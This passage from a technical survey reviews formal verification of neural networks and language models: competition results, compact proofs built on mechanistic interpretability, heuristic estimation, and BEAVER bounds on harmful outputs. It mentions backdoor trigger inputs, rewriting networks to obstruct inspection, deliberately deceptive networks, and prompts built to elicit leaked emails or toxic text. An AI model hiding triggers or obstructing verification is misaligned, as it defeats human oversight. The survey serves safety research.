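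Softmax then computes each token's weight by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of all the exponentials. Liu and colleagues follow the 2020 method here. They bound both the exponential and the reciprocal of the sum with lines, then treat the final multiplication as another product of two uncertain quantities. This loses some accuracy because each token's exponential appears in both the numerator and the denominator of its weight. For example, if two tokens have scores between −0.5 and 0.5, the weight of the first lies between 0.27 and 0.73. Bounding the numerator and denominator separately gives a range from 0.18 to 1.36, although no weight can exceed 1.

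Transformers also normalise the numbers between layers, in the standard version by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. The subtraction is easy to handle because it is linear. For the division, a verifier would have to relax squares, a square root, a reciprocal and another product, and the bounds become useless if the standard deviation might be close to zero. The standard transformers that Liu and colleagues verified leave out this division. Nearly all current language models divide by something similar, so proofs about the simplified design don't carry over to them.

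### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing runs the network on many copies of the input, each with random noise added, and returns the most common output. It doesn't analyse the network's layers. Salman and colleagues cite several versions from 2018 and 2019, which certify robustness with high probability rather than with certainty.

Let f be a classifier, and let G(x) be the class that f returns most often when normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ is added to x. If f returns class A with probability at least p > ½ under this noise, then G returns A for every input within a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. When x moves a short way, the new distribution of noisy inputs mostly overlaps the old one, so the probability of each class can't change much, whatever f computes.

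This last step is an ordinary proof, and the result is probabilistic only because p has to be estimated. If f returns A on all of 1,000 noisy samples, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which certifies a distance of about 0.62 when σ = 0.25. If f returned A on all of 100,000 samples, the certified distance would increase only to about 0.95.

The earlier argument that a black-box verifier must try every input doesn't apply here, because the certificate is about G rather than f. The network f may misbehave on one secret trigger input, but the noise will almost never produce exactly that input, so the trigger has almost no effect on the vote. The network itself is no safer than before, and anyone who wants the guarantee has to run it many times for each answer.

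Smoothing works for very large networks because it only requires running them. For text, the noise can be random word deletions or replacements, and the guarantee then covers prompts that differ from the original by a few words. This suits a guardrail classifier, which has only a few possible outputs. For a model that writes long answers, a judge would first have to label each answer as a success or a failure. The certificate would still cover only prompts within a few words of one that someone had already tried.

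Some of the tools that Ladner and colleagues describe use other statistical methods. NNV and n2v can fall back on conformal prediction, which uses a random sample to estimate a range that will contain most future outputs. SobolBox samples inputs, searches near the most extreme outputs for a violation, and may report a property as proved if it finds none. Its description calls these results "high-confidence but unsound".

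## What verifiers have proved, and on what size of network

The annual Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) is the clearest evidence of what these methods can do. Researchers propose benchmarks, each with some networks and a list of claims about them, and the organisers run every tool on rented computers of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets no points for answering "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Most benchmarks allow up to about six hours in total, which leaves between 20 seconds and 20 minutes per claim.

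*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that the organisers ranked seven tools on a main track of 16 benchmarks. The 2026 main track had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks, with 467 networks and 3,373 claims. α,β-CROWN won every year from 2021 to 2026. In 2026 it settled 3,164 claims, or 94%, on a machine with a single 24-gigabyte GPU. Ladner and colleagues report that it proved 1,982 of these and found counterexamples to the other 1,182.

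The high rate partly reflects which claims people submit. Almost a third of them concern tiny text classifiers, and α,β-CROWN settled all of those. But verifiers have also improved on older benchmarks. When Katz and others first verified the networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, some proofs took days and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 claims about these networks, with a limit of 116 seconds per claim.

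α,β-CROWN failed on 209 claims, and 206 of these were about networks that classify images or find objects in them. Vision transformers, which apply attention to pieces of an image, account for 77 of the failures but only 6% of all claims.

### Why the number of parameters misleads

The largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, has 138 million parameters. It was easier for α,β-CROWN to analyze than vision transformers about 2,000 times smaller.

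| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What each claim covers | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet-16, a photo classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | One photo, with changes to between one input value and all of them | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | Small ranges for every input | 20 of 21 |
| Lattice networks (synthetic) | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | Every input between −2 and 2 | 32 of 32 |
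| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | One photo, with each colour value changed by at most 1/255 | 123 of 200 |
| Aircraft advice | 13,000 | 5 | A range of flight situations | 186 of 186 |
| Text classifiers | 4,000 | 30 | A box around variants of one sentence | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Safety checks for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | Every state within fixed limits | 12 of 12 |

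Verification time depends more on the size of the input region than on the number of parameters. If the inputs can barely change, few ReLU units are undecided, and extra parameters mostly make the matrix multiplications larger, which GPUs handle quickly. α,β-CROWN took less than 30 seconds on each of 15 of the 18 claims about VGGNet-16, and about 18 minutes on each of the other three.

The number of inputs matters because a verifier can also split the input region. Splitting the ranges of two inputs into 100 parts each gives 10,000 pieces, which is manageable even for a network with 67 million parameters. Doing the same with 30 inputs would give 10⁶⁰ pieces, so the verifier has to split on the network's units instead. Some of the image generators are vision transformers too, but they have only five inputs.

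Developers can also train a network to be easier to verify, though this tends to make it less accurate. One benchmark uses six image classifiers trained this way. Before the competition, its author ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 claims about each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per claim. For changes of up to 2/255 per colour value, one network classified 84% of small photos correctly, and the verifier could certify 66%. A wider version classified 85% correctly, but the verifier could certify only 60%, and the claims that ran out of time rose from 7% to 14%. For changes of up to 8/255, accuracy was only about 57% and the certified share about 35%. Ordinary networks classify more than 95% of the same photos correctly. Training a language model for verification might cause a similar loss, which could affect its useful capabilities as well as the dangerous ones.

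Two networks that compute the same function can differ in how hard they are to verify. The program ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that its outputs stay the same but more of its units are undecided. α,β-CROWN still settled all 120 claims in a benchmark built with ReluSplitter, while Bright, another branch-and-bound tool, settled 82. A developer could rewrite a network in a similar way to obstruct an inspection.

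### What the claims say

Most of the claims concern robustness to small changes in a single example. Others limit the range of an output, as in the aircraft benchmark. A third kind, monotonicity, requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output. For example, a network that estimates how many database records match a query should not give a lower estimate when the query becomes broader. A smaller second track included 50 monotonicity claims about the aircraft networks, all of which were false.

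In one control benchmark, a network steers a simulated drone, and a second network computes a quantity that should keep falling until the drone is steady. If the quantity always falls, the drone can't drift away or circle forever. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each proved 68 of the benchmark's 80 claims and refuted the other 12, and no other tool proved any.

The safety checks for control systems come closest to a claim about all prompts, because they cover every state the system can be in, not only inputs near one example. But the networks checked have at most six inputs.

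A claim that a model lacks a capability has the same form as a limit on an output, since it requires the judge's score to stay below a threshold for every allowed input. These tools can check the claim only if it can be written in VNN-LIB, the language participants use for specifications. Version 1.0 could describe only one run of one network, so people had to build anything more complicated into the network itself. For a benchmark on power grids, they added layers that use sines and cosines to compute how far the network's answer exceeds physical limits. Version 2.0, released in 2026, allows nonlinear formulas, several networks, and several runs of the same network in a single claim.

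With these additions, one could write a simple claim that a language model lacks a capability. Suppose the prompt has 1,000 tokens, the answer has 100, and the software always picks the most probable token. The specification would describe 100 runs of the model, require each new token to have the highest score, and pass the answer to a second network that acts as the judge. The image-generator benchmark already has such a judge. One network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, another estimates the distance from the picture, and the claim to be verified is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance.

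Stronger claims fit the VNN-LIB format less well. A success rate is an average over random choices, while a VNN-LIB claim has to hold for each input separately. A search engine or code interpreter isn't a neural network, so someone would have to model it first. A claim about fine-tuning would have to cover changes to the weights. NNV can analyse small changes, but the competition's benchmarks treat weights as fixed.

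The main obstacle is size. If a model represents each token with 4,096 numbers, a 1,000-token prompt has about 4.1 million inputs, 27 times as many as VGGNet-16. The claims about VGGNet-16 also cover only images close to one photo, while a claim about all prompts has to cover any token at any position.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that a claim about many prompts is tractable only if the set of prompts has a compact description, such as a simple grammar, that the verifier can use directly. They also argue against training the model so that its outputs can change only slowly as its inputs change, as a possible shortcut. Such limits become very loose over many layers, and they keep attention from focusing sharply on one token, which a model needs to do to follow an algorithm.

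### Proofs about language models

Researchers have obtained certificates that involve much larger language models, but only by making some other part of the problem very small.

The competition's text benchmark leaves the language model out of the proof. The language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and a classifier with one hidden layer of 128 units sorts the resulting lists of 30 numbers into two classes. One version of the classifier recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine. The benchmark's designers take a sentence, change some characters or words or have a chatbot rephrase it, and draw the smallest box that contains all the resulting points. The claim to be proved is that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box.

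The best tools proved 418 of these claims and refuted 662. Each refutation is a list of 30 numbers that may not be produced by any sentence. A proof covers a new rephrasing only if Sentence-BERT places it inside the box, and the verifier doesn't check whether it does.

Kezins and colleagues' certificates for guardrail classifiers have the same limitation. They cover only the classifier's last step, so computing them takes very little time even if billions of parameters come before it. Kezins and colleagues also described harmful texts with a mixture of bell-shaped clusters instead of boxes, which gives certificates that hold only with a certain probability.

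In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed a whole language model, but only over a tiny region of inputs. Their largest complete test used GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019. The certificate guarantees that the model's prediction stays the same when the numbers that represent the prompt change slightly. By their own calibration, changes of the size they mostly studied are only 3% to 7% as large as the smallest change that would replace one token with another. The region therefore contains only one prompt, and running the model on that prompt would also show what it predicts.

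These certificates for the whole model also rely on an estimate of the error from approximating several layers with a linear function. A proved bound on this error exists, but on a small test model it was at least 75 times as large as an estimate from random samples, so Zhang and colleagues used the estimate, doubling it for GPT-2 as a safety margin. They found no counterexamples in the 450 cases they searched, but the largest error in a sample can still be smaller than the true maximum.

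They also tried a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, checking only whether the token that receives the most attention stays the same. They certified this in 41% of cases, while a search for counterexamples suggested it might hold in up to 91%. Each sample took about 45 minutes.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) used larger and more realistic regions, including sentences with words replaced by synonyms. But they verified only how closely a simpler network matches the model, one layer at a time. Because verifiers can't yet handle the full model, they ran altered sentences through the earlier layers and drew a region around the results, so the result for an altered sentence they didn't run could fall outside it. They also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed the model's predicted next token 21% of the time, so even a perfect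 verifier would often find that the model isn't robust to synonyms.

So far, proofs that cover a whole transformer and more than a tiny region have been limited to small models. The competition's two vision transformers have two or three layers with three attention heads each, and they omit the usual normalisation. α,β-CROWN proved 61.5% of the claims about them. These were hard cases, since the designers had removed the easiest claims and nearly all those with known counterexamples. Liu and others' method handled models with up to six layers, for small changes to a word. *ZonoGPT* (2026), by NeuralSAT's developers, begins work on larger models by proposing a way to represent sets of values inside GPT models.

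Memory is another limit, because bound propagation has to store the lines that bound each unit as well as the weights. Vorobyov and Ilyushin calculate that the weights of a single layer with 262,144 units and 4,096 inputs take up about 4 gigabytes. Storing an upper line for every unit in terms of those inputs would take about another 4 gigabytes, and so would storing the lower lines. α,β-CROWN normally has to fit all of this on one GPU, so Vorobyov and Ilyushin split the matrices across several, as developers do when they train large models. This makes room for wider layers but doesn't reduce the number of cases that branch and bound may have to check.

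### Whether the verifiers are right

The tools gave 1,135 wrong answers in the 2026 main track. Agate, a new tool by a single developer, gave 955 of them, which its developer blames on a last-minute bug that produced invalid counterexamples. Seven other tools gave the remaining 180, including 94 from NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, PyRAT and three others gave none.

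This count can miss false proofs. When one tool reports a proof and another a counterexample, the organisers run the network on the counterexample to check which is right. If no tool finds a counterexample, a false proof goes undetected. For example, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 claims in a vision transformer benchmark, at about one second each, including the 77 that α,β-CROWN couldn't settle. ACT may use a much better method, or it may have a bug. It gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The vision transformer benchmark's designers warn that it may not expose unsound tools, because they removed most of the claims with known counterexamples.

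Two benchmarks test the tools more directly. SoundnessBench has 60 claims, and its designers gave some of them counterexamples that the usual search methods miss. α,β-CROWN's only wrong answer was on this benchmark, and NeuralSAT gave eight. The other benchmark translates 100 logic puzzles into networks, much as Katz and others did to show that verification is NP-complete. Half the puzzles have a solution, and the designer knows which.

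The logic puzzles also show how much easier it is to refute a claim than to prove one. NNV and its successor n2v found counterexamples for all 50 solvable puzzles but couldn't prove that any of the other 50 is unsolvable. α,β-CROWN settled all 100. Its success doesn't contradict the worst-case theorem, because these puzzles have at most 100 variables.

Even a correct proof may not apply exactly to the program that people run, because computers round numbers. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but doing the subtraction first gives 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs on different hardware.

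In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample for the same claim could both count as correct. In 2026, the input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers computed the output with a fixed version of standard software. If the output missed the specification by at most 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample still got full points, but the counterexample didn't count against tools that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this is a compromise, because the standard software also rounds. PyRAT's developers say their tool allows for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor.

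Rounding is likely to matter more for language models. Developers often store each weight in 16 bits or fewer, and a GPU may add numbers in a different order depending on how many requests it is handling. A certificate would have to cover every possible order or require particular software and hardware.

### A verifier written by an AI agent

Vibecheck came second in 2026, with 2,279 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344, and settled 3,108 claims. Two researchers at Stony Brook University made it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Both also worked on nnenum, a tool written before such agents were common, which settled 1,378 claims and gave 58 wrong answers.

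An expert team can now apparently build a competitive verifier in a few months. This should make it much easier to support a new kind of layer or number format, or to adapt a tool to one particular model. Many of the weaker results in the competition came from a lack of such support or adaptation. For example, several tools skipped benchmarks because they couldn't handle the network's operations.

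But Vibecheck mostly combines methods that others had published, and it has similar trouble with transformers, proving 111 of the 200 claims about them. Better programming alone doesn't help much when the number of cases doubles with each undecided unit, since a program 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more such units. AI systems could help more by discovering better methods than by writing code for known ones.

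Checking a verifier's results independently is also more useful when AI wrote its code. A verifier can write out its proof step by step for a small separate program to check, so that a bug in the verifier can't produce a false certificate unnoticed. The competition doesn't require such proofs yet, though the organisers name them as a long-term goal. A regulator would have good reason to ask for them, whoever wrote the verifier.

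## Proofs built on an understanding of the network's mechanism

The tools in the verification competition work from a network's weights, without any account of how the network solves its task. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which algorithm a trained network runs from its weights and internal values. When the algorithm is known, a proof can follow its steps and may not need to check every input. For example, the proof about Bollig's three-unit network needed only two cases because a person could see from the formula why the output always equals the larger input.

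### A transformer that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on trained transformers. The main task, Max-of-4, is to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. They trained 151 models, each with one attention head and no ReLU units, from different random starting weights. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so they could also run every model on all of them, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

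The researchers studied one model closely and then confirmed that the others work the same way. Each step up in value multiplies the attention a number receives by about 3.4, so a number five larger than the next largest gets nearly 500 times as much. The head then copies the number that received the most attention to the output. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of inputs. The order of the numbers has almost no effect, and neither does the direct path that carries the last number to the output without passing through attention.

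To turn this account into a proof, Gross and colleagues write a program that computes a number from a model's weights. They prove that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the model's true accuracy. A mistaken account of the mechanism therefore leads to a weak bound rather than a false one, so a regulator wouldn't have to trust whoever explained the network. Gross and colleagues measure a proof's length by how much arithmetic the program does.

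One of their proofs uses the fact that attention adds up a contribution from each number. On the input 50, 12, 30, 7, the model is right if 50 scores higher than every other answer. Multiplying the difference between 50's score and another answer's score by the total attention weight, which is positive, gives a sum with one term for each number in the input. If order is ignored, the sum for 50, 12, 30, 7 is the average of the sums for 50, 12, 12, 7 and 50, 30, 30, 7. So if the model is right on both of those inputs, it is also right on the original. The program therefore only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, and it accounts for order by assuming the worst possible order.

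Shorter proofs use only two numbers at a time and take the worst case for each part of the network separately. Like interval propagation, they lose accuracy by combining worst cases that no single input produces together. Gross and colleagues recovered some of that accuracy by averaging. If a quantity depends mainly on one number and only slightly on another, they split it into an average, which they handle exactly, and a small remainder, for which they assume the worst case.

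They tried 102 proof strategies on every model, 100 of them variants of these shorter proofs. The table gives averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Look at two numbers at a time, with the averaging trick | 2 million | 70.2% |
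| The same without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Also use the cheapest treatment of attention scores and the direct path | 2 million | 28.3% |

Proofs save much more computation on longer inputs. Max-of-20 has about 10³⁶ possible inputs, and running a model on all of them would take about 10²¹ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The proof that checks inputs with at most three different numbers took less than two minutes and certified an average accuracy of 88.4%. A proof can therefore cover far more inputs than anyone could test, at least for a tiny model whose algorithm is known.

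Gross and colleagues planned to extend the method to modular addition (adding on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2) in transformers that also have a ReLU layer. Later work also covered group operations, such as combining two shuffles of a deck into one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations of networks, since a better explanation should lead to a shorter proof or a tighter bound. But all these tasks have an exact right answer, and researchers chose them partly because the networks that learn them are simple enough to explain.

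### The part nobody has explained

The bounds get weaker because a proof has to account for everything in the network, including the parts that look like noise. In the Max-of-4 models, the attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. The product is almost entirely one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores. This pattern is about 600 times as strong as the next one, so ignoring the rest causes little error.

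But multiplying out the matrices takes a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues tried simplifying each matrix separately. Each simplification left a small error, and they had to assume in the proof that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the certified accuracy trivial.

Suppose the right answer leads a wrong one by 20 points, and 1,000 unexplained components can each change the lead by up to 0.1. Together they could reduce it by 100, so a proof that has to allow for the worst case fails. If each component added or subtracted 0.1 at random, the total change would typically be about 3, and the right answer would almost always win. Proving this for a particular network requires a reason why the changes mostly cancel out. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases no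 short, understandable reason exists.

The bounds also tended to be tighter for models whose attention scores were closer to a single pattern, even when the proofs were equally long. Developers might therefore get better proofs by training networks with simpler mechanisms, or by building the mechanism themselves.

### A verified circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Somani (2026) took the second route in *Towards Verifiable Transformers* and aimed to verify a *circuit*, a small set of a network's components that together perform a task. The task was to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it, single or double. The specification compares only the scores of these two marks, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee that the model would write either of them.

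Somani first looked for circuits in a trained model about the size of GPT-2 small by keeping some connections and setting the others to zero. Small circuits that were right on every prompt used to select them repeatedly failed on a few new ones. One 17-connection circuit for quotation marks was right on 511 of 512 new prompts. For matching brackets, which requires the same algorithm with different symbols, the only circuit that worked on new prompts used all 144 of the model's attention heads.

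So Somani changed the model to make it easier to verify. The model already used simpler functions in place of softmax and the usual activation function. Further training let Somani remove normalisation with little loss of quality. Somani then replaced two attention heads with short programs that select earlier tokens by fixed rules. The final circuit needed only one of these programs, along with the first layer's ordinary units.

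For 1,280 listed prompts, Somani proved that the circuit chooses the right mark, that irrelevant changes to the text don't affect the choice, and that each of the circuit's three connections is necessary for some of the prompts. Somani also proved that the choice stays the same if every number in the circuit's final internal list changes by up to 0.01. The checks took 67 seconds in total. Somani acknowledges that running the 1,280 prompts would be enough to show that the choices are right. The proof adds more for the changes of up to 0.01, because there are infinitely many of them.

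The certificate applies to a constructed replacement, and Somani doesn't claim that the original model closes quotations the same way. The certificate also covers only the listed prompts, and Somani reports an unlisted input on which the circuit fails.

Somani's most useful result for claims of absence came before the replacement, when the model was still right on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts after the two selected heads were removed. Other components could do the same job, so it would have been wrong to conclude that the model could no longer close quotations. Removing the whole circuit selected at that stage reduced the score to 710, compared with about 640 for guessing.

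Retraining the whole model around the programs didn't make it depend on them. The retrained model reached a perfect score, but it made the same choices when Somani removed both programs. Somani then froze all the other weights and trained only the programs' connections. This prevented training from creating a new way to bypass the programs, but the existing one remained.

### Replacing the transformer with an automaton

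Another approach is to approximate the whole network with something easier to analyse. Agarwal and colleagues propose weighted automata. A weighted automaton's state is a fixed-length list of numbers, and each token in its vocabulary has a matrix. The automaton reads a token by multiplying its state by that token's matrix. Its output is a weighted sum of the state at the end of the text. Long-established algorithms can compare two automata or check one against a rule, such as a ban on a certain phrase.

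The conversion has two steps:

1. Attention computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another. A program that reads the text from left to right can therefore keep running totals for both sums.
2. A table has a row for each possible beginning of a text and a column for each possible ending, and each entry is the model's output on the combined text. If all the rows are combinations of r of them, an automaton with r numbers in its state can reproduce the table exactly. Otherwise, a standard method finds an approximation.

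Agarwal and colleagues do this only for transformers with one layer. The running totals depend on the query that attention computes for the last token. In the first layer, this query depends only on that token, so there are at most as many cases as tokens in the vocabulary. In later layers, the query also depends on all the preceding text, so the number of cases grows with each token of that text.

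Even for one layer, the basic method takes too much computation to be practical. To cover texts of up to two tokens, it fills the table with the model's output for every combination of a beginning and an ending, each up to two tokens long. With a vocabulary of 100,000, that is about 10²⁰ entries, while testing every two-token prompt takes only 10¹⁰ runs. Building the automaton this way therefore takes more computation than the exhaustive test it is meant to avoid. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that sampling or other shortcuts could shrink the table, but they haven't tried the method on real transformers.

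They also describe a statistical test of whether a model's output distribution is close to that of a known automaton. The test allows a small total difference between the two distributions, and a rare dangerous output could fit within that difference.

### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way to handle unexplained noise is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, has described its research as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Its approach, heuristic estimation, treats quantities as unrelated until someone gives a reason to think otherwise.

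Suppose a model produces a harmful output only when two internal conditions both hold, and each holds for one prompt in 1,000. Without knowing how the conditions are related, one can prove only that both hold for at most one prompt in 1,000. A heuristic estimate would start at one in a million, assuming the conditions are independent. If someone then noticed that the same phrase triggers both, the estimate would rise to about one in 1,000. Even a well-reasoned heuristic estimate isn't a certificate, because new information can force it upward, which never happens to a proved upper bound.

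ARC's latest result is *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which covers ordinary layered networks without attention, with random weights and before any training. Wu and colleagues estimate a network's average output when its inputs are drawn from a normal distribution. They calculate the approximate distribution of the values in each layer from that of the layer before, instead of running the network on many random inputs and averaging the outputs, as most people would.

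For a single ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. A formula gives this immediately, while an average over 10,000 samples would typically be off by about 0.006. For a whole network, Wu and colleagues track the mean of each unit and how pairs of units vary together. More accurate versions also track how far the values depart from a normal distribution.

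They proved that, for networks of fixed depth and high enough accuracy, the running time of their best method grows with the network's width n, while the time for sampling grows with n². The theorem assumes that the activation functions are polynomials, but the method also worked with ReLU in experiments. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched sampling's accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The advantage was even larger for rare outputs. But with eight hidden layers, the most elaborate versions of the method did worse than sampling.

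The guarantee applies to the average error over random weights, so it doesn't bound the error for any particular network. Training also makes the weights far from random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explains that particular complicated relationships between units can then become important and that the current method doesn't track them. ARC hopes to give the estimator "advice" about which relationships matter and to update this advice after every training step. It expects this to be much harder than the work on random networks, although an earlier post, *Competing with sampling*, reported some progress on trained two-layer networks.

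ARC's broader conjecture is that analysing a network can produce any estimate that sampling can, at least as accurately, if the analyst knows how the network's weights were selected. If this is true, an analyst could estimate how often one chess network beats another without having them play. Wu and colleagues think that handling trained or deliberately deceptive networks will probably require a record of the training or selection process, which an inspector who receives only the finished weights would not have.

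### From what a network does to what it cannot do

In principle, a compact proof is easy to adapt to show that a capability is absent. Gross and colleagues' method can put a lower bound on the average of any precisely defined score. If the score is 1 when the judge rejects an output and 0 when it accepts one, a lower bound on the average gives an upper bound on the model's success rate.

This bound is an average over prompts drawn from a stated distribution, but a claim about all prompts has to hold even for the prompt most effective at eliciting the capability. The Max-of-4 proof that certified 95.3% leaves about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs uncovered, nearly 60 times as many as the models get wrong. This gap hardly matters for showing that a model is usually right, but a single uncovered prompt could be the one that elicits a dangerous capability. Heuristic estimates have the same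 limitation because they are also averages over a distribution.

The unexplained parts of a network also matter more when proving that a capability is absent than when proving that it is present. If a mechanism makes the right answer win by a wide margin, the proof can tolerate some noise without explaining its source. When a capability is absent, there may be no mechanism to explain. The proof has to show that no combination of components produces the capability, and the unexplained components could be the ones that do. Somani's measurement shows that a network can have a second way to do even a task as simple as closing a quotation.

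Compact proofs may be more useful for narrow claims that depend on a dedicated mechanism. For example, a network might contain components that always push the score of one particular token far below the others. A proof could then describe how those components work and show that the rest of the network can't raise the score enough to offset them. But a claim that a model can't help with a weapon covers many possible answers, and no single mechanism is likely to block all of them.

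Without such a mechanism, the proof would need a nearly complete account of the network. Gross and colleagues call it an open question whether their approach can scale to larger models, largely because scaling depends on how well people can understand those models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to understand neural networks' mechanisms fully, but has moved over the past year towards work that it expects to help with safety within 18 months. The team made this change partly out of concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models become more capable. Lindsey also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much more without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so more of the computation has to be explained from the model's internals. Google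 DeepMind's interpretability team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, and that earlier networks looked tangled mainly because of ordinary, fixable design problems. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. If it is right, researchers could find mechanisms much faster, and more kinds of compact proof might become possible. But some neurons would remain unexplained, and knowing what a neuron responds to doesn't limit how much it can contribute to an output. Gross and colleagues understood nearly everything important about their one-layer models, yet their shortest proofs could certify at most about 70% accuracy.

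## Bounds on what large models output

Verifiers fail on models far smaller than a chatbot because they have to cover many inputs at once. A proof about a single prompt avoids that difficulty. Anyone with the weights can run the model on that prompt and read off the probability of every possible next token, however many parameters the model has, so the proof only has to cover the random choice of tokens. Researchers can now prove bounds on models with billions of parameters for this single-prompt claim, which is the weakest of the four claims of absence.

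### A tree of possible responses

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) presents a program of the same name that computes a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a model's response to a given prompt is acceptable. A judge, which can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same response, decides which responses are acceptable.

BEAVER builds a tree that starts from the empty response and adds one token per branch, multiplying the token probabilities along the way. It then repeats three steps:

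1. It picks the most probable response that it hasn't settled yet.
2. If that response is unfinished, it runs the model once and adds a branch for each possible next token. If the response is finished, it runs the judge.
3. It updates the bounds. The lower bound is the total probability of the responses that the judge has accepted. The upper bound is 1 minus the total probability of those it has rejected.

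Suppose a model knows the password "swordfish", a user asks for it, and the judge rejects any response that contains it. Each word is one token.

| Run of the model | Branches it adds | What the judge settles | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, on the empty response | "Sorry" 0.70, "swordfish" 0.20, all other tokens 0.10 | Nothing yet | 0 to 1 |
| 2, on "Sorry" | End of response 0.63, all other tokens 0.07 | Accepts "Sorry" | 0.63 to 1 |
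| 3, on "swordfish" | End of response 0.16, all other tokens 0.04 | Rejects "swordfish" | 0.63 to 0.84 |

After three runs, the probability of an acceptable response lies between 0.63 and 0.84. The gap of 0.21 is the total probability of everything still unsettled. Further runs can only narrow it, so the program can stop at any time and still return valid bounds. In this example, the judge could also have rejected "swordfish" before the end of the response, because no later token can remove the password. That would have settled the whole 0.20 at once and lowered the upper bound to 0.80.

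BEAVER stops after a set number of runs, or when every unsettled response is less probable than a chosen tolerance. Wadhwa and colleagues proved that no method that extends one response per run can reach a given tolerance in fewer runs than BEAVER.

### Risky, safe and open prompts

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five publicly available models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on three tasks: revealing private email addresses, writing insecure code and writing toxic text. They drew 300 prompts per task, each combining a request with instructions meant to bring out the unwanted behaviour. They limited responses to 16 tokens for the email task and 32 for the other two. To judge the responses, they used a list of 3,294 email addresses, a set of rules for spotting insecure code, and a small network that scores toxicity.

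They called a prompt risky if the upper bound was below 90%, safe if the lower bound was at least 90%, and open otherwise. The table gives the number of risky, safe and open prompts, in that order.

| Model | Email addresses | Insecure code | Toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
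| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

Each prompt took about two minutes for code and toxicity, and a few seconds for addresses. The largest model needed two GPUs and the others needed one. On toxicity, BEAVER certified prompts as risky 7.6 times as often as a method that drew complete responses at random, and it used less than a quarter of the runs. Random sampling keeps drawing the same probable responses or rerunning the model on openings it has already explored.

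A prompt counts as "safe" here if at least 90% of responses to it are acceptable, which is a weak standard. A safe prompt may still produce an unacceptable response up to 10% of the time, so someone who sent it seven times could have a better than even chance of getting one.

Risk is often easier to certify than safety. To show that a prompt is risky, the program only has to find unacceptable responses with a total probability of just over 10%, but to show that it is safe, the program has to find acceptable ones that add up to 90%. A judge can often reject a response partway through, but it can accept only a finished one. Acceptable responses may also be worded in a great many ways. Wadhwa and colleagues had this problem with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. They sampled the reasoning and then bounded the answer that followed. In 301 cases on the toxicity task, the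 reasoning ended in a decision to refuse, but BEAVER could certify only one of the answers as safe, because the model could phrase a refusal in so many ways.

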